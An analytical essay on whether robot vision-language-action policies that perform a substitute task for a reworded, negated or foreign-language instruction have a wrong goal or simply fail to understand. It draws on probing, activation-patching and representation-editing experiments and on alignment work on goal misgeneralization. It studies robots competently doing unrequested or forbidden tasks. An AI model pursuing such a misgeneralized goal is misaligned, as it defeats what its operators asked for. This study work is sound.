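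Langosco and colleagues compared how well goal pursuit and a fixed rule explained the paths that policies took in a small gridworld. They scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the paths, so a lower score means the explanation made the paths more probable. For a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, goal pursuit scored 14.1 and a fixed rule scored 30, so this counts as goal misgeneralization. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly everywhere else, goal pursuit scored 72 and a fixed rule scored 69, so this counts as a capability failure.

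The bowl episode is harder to classify this way. The bowl and the cabinet are roughly where they were in training, so a rule that replays the bowl demonstration would produce the same path as a policy that aims to get the bowl onto the cabinet. In the gridworld, moving the start or the goal made it possible to distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose in complex environments, and nobody has computed these probabilities for a VLA.

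Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, and the verdict then depends on how one describes that goal:

- If the intended goal is to get the wine bottle onto the cabinet, the policy is capable of it, as its English results show. It did something else competently, so this is goal misgeneralization.
- If the intended goal is to do what this Greek sentence asks, the policy also needs to read the sentence. If it can't, this is a capability failure.

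Shah and colleagues count a model as capable if a little tuning or prompting would make it perform well. Many policies would meet this generous standard for English rewordings. Watts and Cui gained 45 points on a few phrases by changing words such as "burner" to "stove", but that removes the unfamiliar wording, so it arguably tests the policy in a different setting. Fine-tuning is a fairer test, and further training with varied phrasings restored the performance that the original OpenVLA had lost. Shah and colleagues don't say how quick the tuning must be, but this training was surely quicker than learning to control a robot from scratch.

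The policy does worse on the same test in the Greek case. It had probably trained on that exact sentence, yet it never moved the bottle when given it. For that training run, "can't read the sentence" seems a better description than "has the wrong goal".

One of Shah and colleagues' own examples is a clearer case. They prompted a language model with ten dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, the model asked for the value of 6, then answered 8 after the user supplied it. The model could evidently do the sum, but it asked a pointless question because every example had contained a question. When a robot places the bowl, we can tell that it can grasp and carry, but not whether it can understand the sentence.

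If the robot has a wrong goal, there is also the question of which one. In Shah and colleagues' examples, the unintended goal also fits what the model did in training. The goal "put the bowl on the cabinet" doesn't fit, because the policy learned ten tasks and did each on command. A better candidate is a surface-keyed goal, meaning a learned objective selected by the form of the words and not by their meaning. One such goal, "do the task whose trained sentence looks most like this one", fits the training data perfectly.

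Shah and colleagues also look for a task at which the model does nearly as well as possible in the new setting. The robot meets this criterion for one sentence, since it placed the bowl about eight times in ten. Meeting it across many sentences would require a rule that predicts which tasks the robot substitutes, and Kirouane and colleagues couldn't find one. A goal tied to surface features is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has yet specified such a goal precisely enough to attribute it to a policy.

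### Whether the correct meaning is present but unused

Yin and Zhang (2026) argue in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* that, roughly, the policy identifies the right task internally but still performs a different one. If so, "failure to understand" is a poor description of the fallback.

They showed each policy a first camera image from the LIBERO-Goal kitchen and recorded the short sequence of movements aᵖ that it predicted for a reworded instruction. With the image unchanged, they recorded the movements aₖ for each of the ten trained instructions. They subtracted an average movement μ from each sequence, scaled the results to the same length, and measured the distance:

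D(aᵖ, aₖ) = ‖ (aᵖ − μ)/‖aᵖ − μ‖ − (aₖ − μ)/‖aₖ − μ‖ ‖

The rewording passes if the closest of the ten belongs to the commanded task. Random guessing would pass 10% of the time. The rewordings were mild, such as "place the bottle of wine atop the cabinet".

| Policy | Closest movements belong to the commanded task | Success, trained wording | Success, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5% | 94% | 56% |
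| SmolVLA | 51.6% | 92% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 94.1% | 96% | 90% |

All three policies easily beat chance, so rewording doesn't remove all information about the task. But for VLA-Adapter and π0.5, the first column is only a little higher than the last. Most of their passes could come from sentences that the policy went on to follow, which would tell us little about the failures. If the rates carry over from one test to the other, in at least 45% of cases SmolVLA began with movements closest to the right task and then failed, which looks more like doing the right task badly than having a wrong goal.

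Yin and Zhang then intervened in VLA-Adapter, where a language model passes its output to a separate action module. They ran the policy on a reworded instruction but, just before the last block of the action module, replaced the language model's output with its output for the trained wording. This removed 96.8% of the difference in predicted movements and raised success from 60% to 96%. Inserting the output for a different task shifted the predicted movements towards that task.

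They conclude that the task information survives the language model and that the action module mishandles it. The swap alone doesn't establish this, because it supplies the action module with the right answer and so would restore success even if the language model had completely misinterpreted the rewording.

A second intervention avoids that problem. They used eight of the tasks to estimate 32 directions in the language model's output that separate trained wordings from rewordings, then removed those directions from the output for the other two tasks. The gap between the movements for the two wordings fell from 0.436 to 0.228, whereas removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. Success rose from 55% to 90% in 20 episodes. The directions came from other tasks, so removing them couldn't have added information about which task to do. That information must already have been in the output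 for the reworded sentence.

This is the best evidence that a policy can represent the right meaning and fail to act on it, though 20 episodes is a small test. Another result also supports this. Yin and Zhang gave the language model a fixed dummy image while the action module still saw the real scene, and success on the 4,092 LIBERO-Para rewordings rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. The sentences evidently contained usable information that the policy lost when it processed them together with the changing image.

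The finding may be specific to VLA-Adapter. Replacing the internal state at any single layer recovered at most 10.5% of the difference in movements in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Yin and Zhang also report only whether the robot did the commanded task, so we can't tell how many of the rescued episodes would otherwise have ended in a substitute task.

### Reading the requested object from the policy's internal state

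Jiang and colleagues looked for unused meaning in instructions whose words are familiar but conflict with the scene. They kept each LIBERO-Object scene fixed and asked for a different object in it, which the policy had learned to pick up in other scenes. They did the same on a real robot.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the scene's original target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
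| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Fast-WAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal state as input, on π0.5 and GR00T. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the average state at the positions of the instruction's words.

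The probe results rule out the possibility that the policy loses track of the requested name. They are only weak evidence that the policy understands the instruction, because the name appears in the instruction and a probe may just pick up the word. The probes also worked before fine-tuning on these tasks, so their success doesn't show whether the policy uses the information. Jiang and colleagues say they haven't established a causal mechanism.

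*STAGE* (2026) offers even weaker evidence of this kind. A separate vision-language model identified the requested object from the image and a spatial description in 95.8% of cases, while OpenVLA's "action sensitivity", a measure of whether its action changes with the requested target, was only 7.7%. The image and description therefore contained enough information to identify the object, but another model's success doesn't show that OpenVLA extracted that information.

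Stronger evidence would show that a model links an object's name to its place in the image. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the words for an object attend to the part of the image that contains it. After they moved the wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine objects, π0.5's attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention to the moved object stayed near the average, and both models had already lost the pattern before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

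When Zhang and colleagues blocked this link in π0.5, the arm no longer reached any moved objects. In π0, the arm reached none whether they blocked this link or the direct route from the words to the action. Reaching for an object's old place therefore seems to have different causes in the two models. π0.5 can often locate the object, but another influence overrides this, which is closer to a wrong goal. π0 appears not to locate the object at all, which is closer to a capability failure.

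Jiang and colleagues show a counterexample for π0.5, in which the model's attention stayed on the tomato sauce when they asked for barbecue sauce. This is only one case, but it suggests that π0.5 doesn't always locate the requested object either.

### Editing the representation that selects the task

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tried to find where OpenVLA represents the task it carries out. They worked in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen and checked all ten goal predicates at every step.

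They first copied internal states from a run with one instruction into a run with another. At layer 8 of the network, copying the states at the words that differed between the instructions moved the first predicted action 94% of the way towards the other task's action. By layer 16, the shift had dropped to 18%, and the state at the end of the prompt had the most effect.

Next, they computed the average difference between the states for two instructions and added it while the robot was running. At layer 8, this made the robot do the other task in 12 of 18 runs. Across 158 other runs, neither similar fixed edits at layers 12 to 20 nor patches applied only once before each action redirected the robot. In the later layers, an edit worked only when they repeated it for every part of the action. Doing this at layer 24 redirected 15 of 18 runs.

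OpenVLA therefore has an internal state that selects the task and that researchers can edit. Srivastava and Aqlan call this state a goal representation. The name fits if a goal is whatever determines which task the robot completes, but the same edits would also work on a lookup key that only retrieves a trained behavior. The experiment doesn't show that the policy compares outcomes and prefers one.

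The robot also received instructions about what not to do, such as not to put the bowl on the stove. It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and completed nothing in the other 25. With plain instructions it completed the task 78% of the time, so "not" made no detectable difference. A probe detected the word "not" perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% accuracy at layer 28, but the representation of the forbidden task stayed strong throughout.

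Srivastava and Aqlan describe competent execution of a forbidden task as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition of that term requires the policy to be capable of obeying a prohibition. None of OpenVLA's ten fine-tuning instructions contains a negation, and nobody tested whether a little tuning would teach it what negation means. If the policy never learned how "not" changes a command, its behavior fits the description of a capability failure at least as well.

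A smaller test, closer to the wine bottle case, combined familiar objects and destinations in new ways. In five of its 24 runs, the robot instead did a similar task it had been trained on. For instance, when asked to put the cream cheese on the stove, it put the bowl there.

### Whether the robot simply had to do something

It may be a mistake to attribute any goal to these policies. No demonstration shows a robot holding still, so a policy moves no matter what instruction it receives, and every movement it has learned belongs to some task. A neatly placed bowl would then show only that the policy had to move the arm somewhere and is good at completing a task once it has begun. Jang and colleagues' results support this argument, since training one model to wait stopped it from completing tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless.

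But an agent that has to move can still fail to complete any task. In Srivastava and Aqlan's experiment, OpenVLA failed 79 times with plain trained instructions and completed no task in any of those runs. When they changed the instruction partway through a run, OpenVLA completed no task in 163 of 285 runs and a wrong task in only 23. Having to move also doesn't explain why particular sentences lead to particular substitute tasks.

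Another reply is that some policies adjust to a changed scene while doing the wrong task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that π0.5 followed the wrong object to its new position in each of nine runs. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, moving the object is the kind of perturbation that distinguishes pursuing a goal from following a fixed route.

However, nine runs of one policy with trained wording is a small sample, and every task requires steering the gripper towards a nearby object. The behaviour shows that the policy kept this skill, but it is weaker evidence of what the policy's goal was. π0.5 followed whichever object stood near the target's old place, so "pick up whatever is around here" describes the behaviour better than a goal involving a particular object.

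Langosco and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in CoinRun, where the agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. A comparable test for the bowl would be to give a reworded instruction, wait until the arm sets out, and then move the bowl and put a cup in its place. An arm that follows the bowl would be much better evidence of a goal than one that takes the cup.

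Even if forced movement fully explained the behaviour, it could still count as goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it. They require only that the behaviour can be viewed as accomplishing some goal, and a policy with no way to wait can meet that condition. The forced-movement explanation is better understood as a reason to infer less from the label "goal misgeneralization".

### Why the classification matters

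*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates the practical difference between a wrong goal and a failure to understand, using an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts the state each action will lead to, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and the other the reward of that state, p(rₜ | sₜ). If the agent fails because its predictions of states are poor, improving the first model should help. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, better predictions of states could make things worse, because the agent would plan more effectively for the wrong outcome.

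A VLA trained by behaviour cloning has no such separate parts, and none of the experiments above shows one choosing actions by predicting their outcomes. But a simpler version of the point still applies. Suppose a robot hears "merlot", reaches for the bowl and drops it on the way. If it were trained to grip better, it would complete the wrong task instead of failing harmlessly, and its success rate would stay at zero. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed far more unrequested tasks than the much less reliable SmolVLA, although other capable policies fell in between.

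Better language understanding can also fail to help if the policy doesn't act on it. Yin and Zhang gave VLA-Adapter a second source of language information, T5, a frozen text network that never sees the image. With the original language input still in place, success on reworded instructions rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%. They then gave the two sources different instructions to find out which one controlled the robot. A wrong instruction in the original input cut success to 5.1%, while a wrong one in T5 cut it only to 44.0%, so the policy was still acting on the original input, the less reliable source.

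They then replaced the instruction in the original input with a fixed sentence, "perform the task", and trained the action module from scratch so that it had to rely on T5. VLA-Adapter's success rate rose to 70.9% without any rewordings in training. A similar change raised SmolVLA from 4.5% to 49.1%. π0.5, which already handled rewordings fairly well, still received its original instruction and gained only two points. The remedy for VLA-Adapter was therefore to change what its actions depended on. A developer who had diagnosed only poor understanding might have added T5 and changed nothing else.

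### Observations that would favour each verdict

| Observation | What it would favour | Whether anyone has made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a reworded instruction, removing the effect of the wording restores the commanded task | Wrong goal, because the meaning was present | Yes, in 20 episodes with VLA-Adapter |
| The commanded task is recoverable from the internal state in episodes that end with a substitute | Wrong goal | No |
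| One rule, stated in advance, predicts the substitutes for new sentences | Wrong goal | No, though similarity of internal states picked out 34 of 45 after the fact |
| The arm follows the substitute task's own object when it moves | Wrong goal, not just forced movement | Not with reworded instructions |
| A policy that has learned to wait still does a substitute task when it can't follow a rewording | Wrong goal, not just forced movement | Only for requests that name absent objects |
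| The internal state contains no usable trace of the commanded task | Failure to understand | No, but π0 appears not to locate moved objects |
| The policy still can't follow a sentence after training on it | Failure to understand | Probably, for some Greek sentences |

The 34 of 45 runs from *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* don't show whether the policy had a wrong goal or misunderstood the sentence. Either way, its internal state would resemble that of the task it went on to perform, because the sentence would lead to the wrong task before the arm moved. Most of those requests also didn't match the meaning of any trained task, so the policy had no correct trained task to choose.

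Yin and Zhang's method could fill the most important gap in the table. They would need to check every goal predicate, select the reworded episodes in which VLA-Adapter reliably does a substitute task, and remove the 32 wording directions only in those episodes. If the robot then did the commanded task, the policy must have encoded the command's meaning correctly while doing the wrong task. If it still did the substitute task, a failure to understand would become more likely, although the method might also have missed the relevant directions.
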